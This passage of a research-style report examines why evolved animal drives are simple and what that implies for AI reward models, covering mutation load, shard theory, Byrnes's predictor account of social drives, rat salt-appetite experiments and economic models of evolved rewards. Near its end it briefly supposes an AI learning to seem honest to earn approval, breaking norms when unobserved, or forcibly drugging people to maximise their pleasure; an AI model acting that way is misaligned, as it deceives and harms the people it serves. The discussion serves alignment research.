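U is the average number of new harmful mutations per birth. The formula doesn't include how harmful each mutation is. A mild mutation reduces each carrier's fitness less than a severe one, but it stays in the population longer and reaches more carriers, and the two effects cancel.

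Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use a human mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per site. Everyone has two copies of the genome, so a drive that depends on n sites has

U = 2 × n × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸

if every mutation at those sites does harm. For 10,000 sites, U is 0.00024. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think that only about 40 percent of mutations at functional sites are harmful, which would reduce U in proportion.

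| Sites | Load if every mutation is harmful | Load if 40% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 480,000 (120 kilobytes at 2 bits per site) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 21% | 9% |

A drive that needs 10,000 sites barely reduces fitness, and making it ten times longer would reduce fitness by less than a quarter of one percent. Selection could therefore maintain one elaborate drive, but might not be able to maintain hundreds of very elaborate ones.

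Even these figures are probably too high. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies the formula to the whole human genome, with a U of 2.2, and gets a load of 89 percent. At that load, each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population steady. People have never averaged anywhere near that many, so the formula must leave something out.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object to comparing the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, because no such person will ever exist. They use the fittest person likely to exist in a population of a billion instead. If 5 percent of the genome is functional and a typical harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent in people with two copies, that person is 1.56 times as fit as the average, whereas a person with no harmful mutations would be 4.95 times as fit. Adding another 10 million sites to their formula raises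 the first figure only from 1.56 to 1.59.

Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, object that this approach assumes milder mutations than the evidence supports. They simulated populations with U between 2 and 10. The populations survived because a few very helpful mutations made up for many slightly harmful ones, but compensating in this way slowed their adaptation to a changing environment, on average by about 13 percent at a U of 2 and 55 percent at a U of 10. If the slowdown is roughly proportional to U at low values, a drive with 10 million sites (a U of at most 0.24) would account for less than 2 percentage points of it.

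In one typical run of the same simulations, 56,255 harmful mutations spread through the entire population over 200,000 generations. New harmful mutations reduced fitness by 0.9 percent on average, but those that spread reduced it by only about 0.004 percent, because selection had removed the seriously harmful ones and missed many of the trivial ones. The simulation didn't include drives, but the same should be true of them. A clause such as "avoid this smell, except in a drought" would tend to decay if it were useful to very few animals, however little space it took up.

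Large genetic targets also have an advantage. *Neurogenomics and the role of a large mutational target* proposes that behaviour evolves so quickly partly because nervous-system genes are unusually large, which gives them more sites where a useful mutation can occur.

None of this applies to a reward model. Copies of a file are exact for practical purposes, so a developer can keep a rule that matters once in a million answers without it decaying.

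### Tissue, speed and the first day of life

If hunger uses some thousands of neurons in a mouse, or about one brain cell in 15,000, then a hunger drive ten times as elaborate would need less than a tenth of a percent of the brain's cells. The number of neurons available therefore does little to limit how elaborate a drive with crude inputs can be.

The limit becomes serious when the input is something like a broken promise. Recognising one takes language, a memory of what the other person said and some idea of why they didn't do it. A drive that did all this on its own would need something like a second cortex. Using the existing cortex would take much less extra circuitry, but the drive would then need a connection to the right neurons in it.

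The need to react quickly also favours crude detectors. Mice react defensively to a dark shape that grows overhead, as an approaching hawk would. A slower, more careful detector might tell a hawk from a falling leaf, but that would help the mouse little. If being caught is a thousand times as harmful as running for cover needlessly, a mouse should run whenever the chance of a hawk is above about one in a thousand.

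Many drives and reflexes also have to work before the animal has learned anything. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders can hunt from birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Shuvaev and colleagues use a small model to show why selection would favour this. An animal's chance of surviving each time step is

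1 − α × (1 − c)

where c is how often it acts correctly and α is how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose α is 0.1. An animal that acts correctly 94 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of surviving each step, and one that acts correctly 10 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance. After ten steps without learning, 94 percent of the first kind are alive but only 39 percent of the second. Learning would narrow the gap, but it can't bring back the animals that died first.

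A drive that has to work on the first day of life can use only the cues that an untrained brain can detect, which largely explains why the cues are crude. This explanation doesn't cover drives that start late. Sexual desire, for example, strengthens at puberty, when the brain already has a detailed model of other people that the drive could in principle use.

Developers, by contrast, can finish training a reward model before the policy receives its first score, and the wait doesn't put the policy in danger. The one remaining constraint is computation, because every answer needs a pass through the reward model. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the smaller of two equally good reward models, but they don't need biology to see that.

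### Concepts without an address

Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, argued in 2022 that genes can't attach a drive to most of the things people think about. For example, a genetically specified fear of death would need a circuit that triggers fear when a person thinks about death and stays inactive otherwise. That circuit would have to receive input from the neurons that represent death.

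Turner assumes that the cortex learns its concepts more or less from scratch. Genes set its large-scale layout, but the fine connections start out close to random. The neurons that come to represent death will then differ from one person to another. Because their location isn't fixed in advance, genes can't specify how to wire the fear circuit to them.

Sensory cells have predictable locations, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward. But Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner, has noticed a rival's higher status, or is planning to tamper with their own rewards.

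Genes could tie a drive to a concept's location only if the concept developed in roughly the same place in everybody, and Turner argues that it probably doesn't. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else. A circuit that checked one fixed location would fail in them, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

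The argument is more convincing against a precise connection between a drive and a learned concept than against a rough one. A drive can still influence a concept through cues that usually accompany it, as when a chick imprints on the first large thing that moves near it. Turner has also become much less certain. In August 2022 he gave a 3 percent chance that genes have access to several of the interesting mental events on his list. By October 2024 he had raised it to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a neural network learns from selected data to a selected part of the network. If brain development does something similar, genes might specify roughly where in the brain a concept forms. Such a large change from one technique suggests that his original confidence rested partly on nobody having thought of a mechanism.

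### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whose critique of shard theory came out a few months after Turner's essay, thinks Turner's argument rests on a misunderstanding of evolution. He argues that a mutation alters how the brain develops and spreads if the altered brain works better, so genes never have to find anything in an adult brain. He adds that by Turner's reasoning, genes couldn't code for a spine or a retina either.

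Turner asks what genes build when evolution favours animals that avoid death. This would be a good reply if he claimed that evolution can't favour such animals, but he doesn't. Chemical signals in the embryo can guide the cells of a retina to the same arrangement in every generation. But a child has to learn what death is, and small children often haven't learned it yet.

Miller's main evidence is that human values are heritable. Heritability is a ratio that describes differences within one population:

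heritability = variance associated with genetic differences / total variance

A 2015 meta-analysis that Miller cites covered 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4. Miller adds that heritability often increases with age, as with intelligence, where it rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. He argues that if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else, genetic influence should fade with age.

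Byrnes finds the increase unsurprising. Suppose Alice has innate drives that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she grows up without hearing any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she comes across the ideas and likes them. Her genes now have more effect on her politics than they did in childhood, although no gene refers to politics. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what sort of drive would do this.

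A value can even be heritable without any drive that favours it. Tall people are more likely to do well at basketball and so to enjoy it, which would make a love of basketball partly heritable through genes for height. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, says he would expect genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, so high heritability can't settle which side is right.

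A gene variant whose only effect was to change how people think about seeking power would suggest that genes can act on that concept. Miller describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which thousands of variants each have a tiny effect and influence many traits. This looks more like many small adjustments to general machinery. But he also says that thousands of genes and regulatory elements help build a finger, which genes clearly do specify, so the pattern is only weak evidence for Turner's view.

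Miller is right that genes influence values well beyond food and pain, and that people's failure to imagine a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. But he doesn't explain how genes could single out a learned concept. Genes can most likely influence such concepts only roughly and indirectly.

Turner first presented this as a problem that engineers share, since anyone who wanted an AI to value trees would have to find "tree" somewhere inside a trained network. That comparison is much weaker now, because genes have to specify a drive before the brain has any concepts, whereas a developer can train a language model first and attach the reward afterwards. The developer can ask the model in plain English to score an answer for honesty, or use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in the network's internal activity. Both methods point to a learned concept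 far more directly than genes seem able to, though neither guarantees that the model's idea of honesty will match the developer's in unusual cases.

### How much of the simplicity is constraint

Individual drives are probably crude mostly because of limits on what genes can specify and preserve. Marblestone's spider detector has to work in a brain that has never seen a spider, and it cannot reliably use the concept of a spider that the cortex learns later. Mutations then degrade refinements that are rarely useful. A developer who has a pretrained model and can store it on disk has none of these problems, and would be wrong to give a reward model crude cues just because animals have them.

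Genes are less limited in how many sensory conditions a drive can combine. They could easily have given almost any single drive several times as many conditions, using cues that a newborn brain can already detect. Where a drive stayed simple anyway, the extra conditions may not have helped the animal, and an engineer with different goals could learn little from that. The simplicity would be a reason for caution about complex reward models only if drives with more conditions had left animals worse off.

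## How nuanced values can grow from crude drives

Extra conditions on an innate drive would help an animal very little if learning could supply the nuance. AlphaZero learned fine judgements about king safety from a one-line reward, and human values might grow from crude drives in much the same way. But AlphaZero's reward was correct for every finished game, whereas a crude spider detector gives no signal for a spider behind the sofa. It is also hard for genes to attach a drive to a concept that the brain has yet to learn. Learning therefore has to extend the drive itself to new cases, as well as find ways to satisfy it.

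### From a flinch to the word "spider"

In his 2024 essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (also a preprint, last revised in May 2026), Byrnes explains how this could happen. His simplest example is a fear of spiders.

1. The crude detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering spider. It triggers a flinch, a rise in physiological arousal and a negative reward.
2. A predictor, probably in the amygdala or nearby, takes input from the cortex and learns to forecast the brainstem's reaction.
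3. The forecast feeds back into the hardwired circuit, where a strong enough forecast can set off the reaction without the detector.
4. Someone says there is a spider behind the chair. The detector has nothing to respond to, but the word activates much of the same concept as the sight of a spider. The forecast rises, and the reaction and the negative reward follow.

The predictor learns from its errors:

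new forecast = old forecast + learning rate × (actual reaction − old forecast)

If a full reaction counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the forecast rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 over three encounters with spiders.

For this to work, genes only have to supply the predictor with a broad sample of cortical activity and a record of the brainstem's reactions. The predictor then strengthens its connections from whichever cortical cells were active when the brainstem reacted, so genes don't have to locate the spider concept. This avoids the problem Turner raises about concepts without a fixed location, at least for concepts that often coincide with something an innate detector can pick up.

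The predictor could easily learn the wrong association. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, simple learning would link the fear to Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks a reflex prevents this by forcing the person's eyes and attention onto the spider before the predictor updates.

Thinking about an absent spider causes a different problem. The detector doesn't fire, so ordinary learning would count the forecast as an error, and a single thought would halve it from 0.875 to about 0.44. Byrnes proposes two safeguards. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the forecast causes the reaction it predicts, so there is no error to learn from. The brainstem can also set the learning rate to zero unless the person is attending to what is in front of them. During imagination, the predictor keeps producing forecasts but doesn't change.

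### Why the generalisation has to come before the reward

A value function also generalises, but in *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that this generalisation wouldn't last without a separate predictor.

Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, while knowing about a hidden one brings a reward of 0. The two situations are similar, so the value function might at first assign −0.6 to the hidden spider. But each time the person thinks of a hidden spider and nothing bad follows, the prediction error pushes that value towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, it goes to −0.42, then −0.29, and after ten such occasions it is about −0.02. The person would learn that they can avoid the negative reward by closing their eyes.

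Real hidden spiders sometimes crawl back into view, so a value function that accounts for future events would keep some of the fear while a spider is out of sight. But it would still be a fear of seeing spiders, and closing one's eyes would relieve it as much as leaving the room would.

If the predictor sits before the reward, the thought of a hidden spider itself produces a negative reward of, say, −0.6. The value function's estimate is then correct, so it doesn't change.

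The reward function can therefore be nuanced too, along with the value function and the policy. The predictor helps determine the reward, so this report counts it as part of the reward function. Genes specify a short rule, but an adult's reward function also includes this learned predictor, which may respond to thousands of concepts. In AI terms, the brain would contain something like a reward model trained on labels from a crude detector.

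Mistakes in that component become real rewards and punishments. Someone who once saw a spider in a corner of the basement may keep disliking that corner. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says such a system tends to pursue a "diffuse soup" of things similar to the original reward. This is useful when the similar things matter to the animal, but they may not.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

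The best experimental evidence that a simple drive can act on a learned cue comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers. After the first lever slid out of the wall, a tube squirted a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and the third by nothing.

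After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that cause a strong appetite for salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

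Until then, the rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. When the squirts resumed later that day, signs of pleasure such as paw licking were 40 times as common as on any earlier day. Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the 9 percent solution since the test.

A value function that only stores the results of past experience can't explain this, because everything the rats had learned about the lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). For a single cue, leaving out later rewards, it amounts to

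value now = learned value + log κ

where κ represents the current state of the brain and body. In the rats' normal state κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stands. If the learned value is −2 and salt appetite raises κ to 150, the new value is about +3. Multiplying the learned value by κ would have made the lever more repulsive.

The equation doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed. To explain that, the brain has to remember what the lever predicts, not just how good it was. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the brain recalculates the cue's value from the outcome it predicts and the body's current state. This fits the two-part brain well. The learning subsystem predicts a salty taste, and the steering subsystem scores that taste by how much sodium the body needs. This scoring rule could have evolved without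 rats ever encountering metal levers, because it applies to saltiness.

The effect has limits. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats with a new salt appetite failed to perform actions that would have earned salt until they had tasted it with that appetite. The value of a cue that signals salt directly therefore seems to change suddenly more easily than the value of a plan to get salt.

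The brain circuits responsible are also uncertain. In a separate group of rats, the salt lever and salt appetite together greatly increased activity in areas linked to dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those areas, the nucleus accumbens, did not affect salt appetite.

### Sympathy and approval

No sense organ detects a friend's sadness the way the tongue's receptors detect salt, so Byrnes's proposal for social drives needs more steps than the one for spiders.

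Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that Steven Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A predictor also switches on the signal when a person thinks about someone who isn't there. The signal briefly draws the person's attention away from their own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, the cortex's model of feelings doesn't have to match the person's own body, so it settles on whatever fits the rest of the thought. If the person is thinking about a colleague who looks stressed, the model settles on stress.

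A second predictor has learned from the person's own experience to translate such models into signals that the steering subsystem can use. It now outputs stress, and because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat the stress as Zoe's. In simplified form, the reward is then

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Zoe is a friend (+1), the encounter is moderately important (0.5) and she seems unhappy (−0.8). The reward is −0.4, and the person has a reason to cheer her up. If Zoe is an enemy (−1), the same unhappiness brings a reward of +0.4.

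*Social drives 1* divides the results into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Over time, the same circuit could produce both a desire for others to be happy and a desire for their admiration. Eye contact strongly activates the conspecific signal, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure is likely to be about you.

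These rewards depend partly on what a person thinks. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward when they realise it. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel a little pride when putting on a pair alone at home, because imagining the friends' reaction is mildly rewarding. Byrnes guesses that many people imagine others' reactions like this thousands of times a day.

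Almost all reward functions in AI depend only on actions and their visible results. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and argues that they can't separate a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. As a contrast, he imagines a person who could get their spouse a bubble tea by destroying a planet of happy aliens, without anyone ever finding out. Most people would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. To give an AI a similar reward, a developer would have to base it partly on the system's internal activity.

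The aliens also show why the second safeguard matters. People learn what suffering looks like from others who are present. If they kept updating when the victim was far away and no detector fired, they would learn that distant suffering doesn't count.

### How much of the social account is conjecture

Byrnes says he is very sure of the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the roles of attention and learning rates, and much less sure of the particular social drives, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells set the friend-or-enemy value. Rats free other rats from restraints only if they are on friendly terms, as the circuit predicts. But he admits that a simpler rule, such as a reward for hearing happy squeaks, might explain how rats help one another. The circuit is best treated as an example of how a short rule could produce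 sympathy.

Millidge proposed in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. A brain has to estimate the reward of situations it has never experienced, and the cortex represents "I am in pain" and "my friend is in pain" similarly. The estimate for one should therefore carry over to the other, and evolution would only have to strengthen or restrict this effect.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that some spillover happens but soon disappears. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because they look alike, but the first bite shows that they taste different. Similarly, someone else's hug doesn't produce the sensation that made the learner's own hugs rewarding, so the learner would soon tell the two apart.

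A study described by USC Dornsife looks like evidence against such rapid unlearning. People who received rewards when someone else was joyful began to care more about that person, and they still cared after the rewards stopped. But the participants presumably already had whatever social drives adults have. The pairing may have moved the other person towards "friend" in a circuit like Byrnes's, so the study can't show that caring would arise and last without such a circuit. Byrnes has the better argument about why spillover alone should fade, but his proposed circuit could still be wrong.

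### Habits, language and culture

In shard theory, as in Byrnes's account, simple rewards can lead to complicated values, but shard theory places less emphasis on how the rewards generalise. Suppose a toddler grabs a carton of juice and the sugar triggers a reward. Learning strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before the reward, so the toddler is more likely to reach for juice the next time they see a carton. Another habit might form around making a parent smile. Each of these "shards" influences decisions in the situations that activate it. An adult's values are a large collection of shards that sometimes compete.

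In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says that values influence which plans come to mind as well as how people choose between them. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her to safety, not an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. He adds that people teach one another which of their tendencies to endorse.

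The two theories differ over how long a value can outlive its reward. Byrnes thinks a desire lasts only if it matches a persistent pattern in the rewards. Shard theorists stress that an agent's existing values affect which rewards it receives later. For example, many people refuse to try an addictive drug, so they never experience the high reward that would change their minds. Byrnes uses the same example and adds that some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Both sides therefore accept that a learner can protect a value from the reward function, but they disagree about how often this happens.

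Millidge gives culture and language a larger role. If the brain can learn to value any concept the cortex represents, a person can value justice even though no drive refers to it. People everywhere may want status, but they get it by meeting the standards of those around them, so the same drive leads to very different behaviour in different societies.

Byrnes objects that drives keep influencing people after they are warm and fed. He counts the wish to impress one's friends as a primary reward, like eating. This is partly a disagreement about emphasis, since approval reward offers an explanation for why people adopt their culture's values in the first place.

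If Millidge is even partly right, human drives are a poor example of a crude reward producing good values by itself. The drives have always worked alongside parents, peers and norms built up over many generations. A language model learns about those norms from text, but predicting what people approve of doesn't by itself make a system pursue it.

### Different values, and cruelty

People with similar drives end up with very different values. Some feel sorry for flies, and others feel nothing for them. *Social drives 1* cites indifference to the suffering of slaves as a failure of sympathy toward people who plainly deserved it. Some of the variation probably comes from differences in how strong the drives are, which would fit the heritability of values. But a person can also start to care about bees after reading a blog post or because their friends do, with no change in their innate drives.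 A crude reward narrows the range of values a learner might acquire but doesn't determine which ones it acquires.

The same drives can also produce cruelty. In Byrnes's circuit, classing someone as an enemy reverses the sign of the reward, so the rule that produces compassion also produces pleasure in an enemy's suffering.

Even sympathy towards a friend can backfire. A friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, but a person can stop the unpleasantness without helping, by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine or no longer seeing them as important. With strangers, people sometimes go further and stop thinking of the sufferer as a person. A reward triggered by thoughts is useful for hidden conduct, but it also lets a learner improve its score by controlling what it thinks about.

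### What an engineer would have to copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers how to give something like these drives to a future AI that learns as the brain does. He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. He also wouldn't rely on sympathy alone, because a very capable system that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes approval reward would counteract this by making the system take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes.

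Approval has a problem too, because seeming honest earns it as reliably as being honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. He tentatively prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth, though he imagines a critic calling this a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan".

Writing the short reward rule would be the smallest part of the work. For the rewards to be triggered, the AI would have to use concepts of human emotions when it noticed or thought about people, and code outside its learned network would have to be able to identify those concepts. Byrnes leans towards finding them by inspecting the trained network, though he hasn't worked out how to keep the labels accurate as the network continues to learn. Developers would also have to set the strength of each drive. Byrnes says people at either extreme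 of almost any drive do badly, and that he wouldn't know how to find the right setting without experiments.

Human drives also operate in a human body, at human speed and among people of roughly equal power. Byrnes debates with himself whether an AI would still follow norms if it had no realistic chance of getting caught. He concludes that it could, but only in certain kinds of system.

Pope reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Nobody can list everything that matters about human values, so he would reproduce the process that forms them as closely as possible. He compares this to having a painter copy a picture instead of photographing it. The photograph is more accurate in every respect the camera records, but the painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes. By that reasoning, a short reward function is just one feature of the process, and there is no particular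 reason to copy it without the others.

RLHF has a rough counterpart to Byrnes's predictor, because a reward model extends a limited set of human judgements to new cases. Developers often freeze the reward model while the policy trains, which stops it from unlearning those judgements, much as a zero learning rate does in the brain. But the brain's predictor starts learning again whenever a real spider or person appears, while a frozen reward model gets no corrections, however far the policy's answers move from the ones people judged.

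## Which rewards evolution selects for an animal that learns

Even if genes could encode any reward function, of any length and using any concepts, the one that left the most descendants might still be short. To study which reward functions selection favors, several economists have modeled evolution as a designer that gives an animal a reward function and then lets the animal make its own choices. The designer stands for selection among animals whose inherited reward functions differ.

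Animals find food, warmth and sex rewarding in themselves. The economists' models are meant to explain why, when a reward for offspring alone would be simple to state and would match what selection favours.

### Too few offspring to learn from

One answer is that an animal has too few offspring to learn much from them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the odds reversed. An animal that learns only from its offspring tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more and picks at random after a tie. It settles on A with probability

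4/9 (A did better) + ½ × 4/9 (a tie) = 2/3

An animal with an inherited preference for A always chooses it. It averages 1.67 offspring, 7 percent more than the learner's 1.56. If the two types started equally common, animals with the inherited preference would outnumber learners two to one after ten generations.

AlphaZero could learn from wins and losses alone because it played millions of games. In a stable population, each pair of parents has about two surviving offspring in a lifetime.

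An inherited preference for a particular action helps only while that action stays good. The best place to look for fruit changes too quickly for genes to track, but the benefit of a mixed diet doesn't. In Robson and Robalino's account, evolution therefore sets the rewards for different foods, and the animal learns where to find them. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had already studied animals that choose repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. If an animal's rewards reflect how much each outcome adds to its expected number of offspring, it can adapt quickly to whatever the odds turn out to be.

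### Rewards that make up for poor judgement

A perfect reasoner would need no reward for food. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show when this holds. In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option such as a meal. Its chance of success, meaning survival to reproduce, is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. Success brings a reward of 1, and eating brings an extra reward, y. The animal sees imperfect signs of p and q, turns them into estimates and eats if

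y + estimated p − estimated q > 0

If the animal interprets the signs correctly, the best value of y is zero. It will still make some mistakes, but a reward for eating would only add to them. Its estimates only have to be right in close cases, meaning that whenever eating and not eating seem equally good to the animal, they really are equally good on average.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the animal knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two options seem equal to the animal, eating is better by 1/6 on average. The best reward for eating is 1/3, which recovers nearly half of what the animal loses through poor judgement.

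| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No reward for eating | 50.0% |
| Reward of 1/3 for eating | 52.5% |
| Knows both p and q | 55.6% |

The size of the reward for eating depends on the animal's errors as well as on how valuable eating is. Courtship needs no reward of its own if the animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Where an animal's judgement is nearly worthless, the best reward can be strong enough to override it. People can put off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

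Poor judgement can also make it useful to add conditions to a reward. A hunter may be good at judging whether a hunt is too dangerous but bad at judging whether it can safely skip a meal, because famines are rare and hard to predict. A large reward for meat would send it on hunts that it rightly thinks are dangerous, while a small one would let it walk past a carcass even when it needed the food. Samuelson and Swinkels find that a moderate reward for eating works better if the animal also feels worse when it leaves visible food uneaten. They use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

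### Weighing inherited against personal information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how strongly a reward should pull an animal away from its own judgement. Suppose an animal has to decide how much fat to store for the winter. Its ancestors' experience gives an estimate of the best amount with an error variance of 1, and the animal's own observations give an estimate with an error variance of 4. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

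weight on the inherited estimate = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The animal's own estimate gets the remaining weight of 0.2. If the inherited estimate is 10 units and the animal's own is 15, the animal should store 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 11 units. The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, which is lower than that of either estimate alone.

The animal has no access to the inherited estimate, but a reward can make it act as if it did. If fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount stored, x, and the best amount, one optimal reward is

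reward = expected fitness − 4 × (x − 10)²

The multiplier, 4, is the animal's error variance divided by the inherited error variance. The second term reduces the amount the animal stores from 15 units to 11. If the animal observed much more accurately, with an error variance of 0.25, the multiplier would fall to 0.25 and the animal would store 14 units. A better learner therefore needs weaker innate corrections.

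An animal that makes several unrelated decisions needs a separate correction for each. The best reward function gets longer as inherited information covers more kinds of decision, though each part can stay short. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hike across Baffin Island, where hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total. A strong innate fear of polar bears does little harm, because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on local conditions that only they can see.

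Real animals can't calculate their expected fitness as the formula requires. Rayo and Robson note that a reward defined in other terms could produce the same choices, so the model doesn't predict that animals care about offspring as such.

### One step at a moving threshold

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) derives the simplest reward in these models. It assumes that a brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and that an animal can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness is nearly the same. Under these limits, the best reward gives full happiness for any outcome above a threshold and none for any outcome below it.

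In a made-up example, one route through a forest yields 50 fruits on average and another yields 48, each with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the routes differ by only 0.02 in expected happiness. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 49 fruits, the better route brings happiness on about 54 percent of trips and the worse one on about 46 percent, a difference of 0.08. An animal that notices only differences above 0.05 could tell which route is better only with the jump.

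In a good season the same routes might yield 80 and 78. Almost every trip would then pass the old threshold, and the difference would shrink to about 0.001, so the threshold has to move. In Rayo and Becker's model, it follows the result the animal should expect, given its own past results and those of its peers. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to success and compare themselves with others.

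The step function is a much simpler formula than fitness, but only because something else supplies the expected result. Likewise, the hunger rule was one line long only if the energy deficit was already known.

### Rewards that evolved in simulations

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let rewards evolve in a simulated world of food, carnivores and obstacles. Each creature had an action network that chose its movements and an evaluation network that scored its situation. The world itself supplied no reward, so the creature learned only from these scores. Genes fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network, which the creature then adjusted to get better scores.

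Most of the first creatures had bad evaluation networks. If a network gave carnivores a high score, learning made the creature better at running towards them. After many generations of selection, the evaluations favoured food and safety, and learning became an advantage. Populations that combined learning with evolution generally lasted longer than those that only evolved. The evolved rewards were richer than fitness because they scored several kinds of situation, but each still came from a small network that produced one number.

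Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched directly for the best reward function instead of simulating a struggle for survival. An agent spends a simulated lifetime learning from each candidate reward function, and the search records the agent's fitness, which the agent never sees. The best candidate is the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness. Finding it became known as the optimal reward problem.

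In one experiment, the agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Fitness counted only the time it spent not hungry. The best reward found by the search also depended on thirst, because this helped the agent learn within its limited lifetime that it had to drink before it could eat. In another experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best rewards made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agent had practised by the time the food arrived.

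Both rewards included more than fitness. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would have done just as well with a reward for fitness alone. Samuelson and Swinkels's perfect reasoner needs no reward for food for the same reason.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the site Gwern.net, describes a more ambitious system by Jaderberg and colleagues (2018). A population of 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in a video game. The goal was to win, but a win or loss gives very little information about which of thousands of actions were good. Each agent therefore learned from its own internal rewards, which were again richer than the goal and covered events such as capturing a flag. After each set of matches, mutated copies of the better agents replaced weaker ones, and the mutations included changes to the internal rewards. An agent could still learn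 to collect points while its team lost, but selection for winning would eventually remove that agent.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, asked whether a population could correct a bad reward without outside help. The simulated animals, called Ents, had a reward with seven parts: food, reproduction, pain and changes in four "currencies". One currency was coins, which had no use. Bailey set the starting values by hand, at 0.3 for each coin and 1 for each offspring, then steadily increased the supply of coins until collecting them took so much time that it was fatal.

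In some runs, a mother who had earned more from food than expected for her age passed on a larger reward for food than her own, and one who had earned less passed on a smaller one. The same rule applied to every other part of the reward except pain.

| Condition | Populations that survived, slower increase in coins | Populations that survived, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, no learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
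| Fixed reward, with learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Altered rewards, with learning | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Altered rewards, with learning and genetic evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

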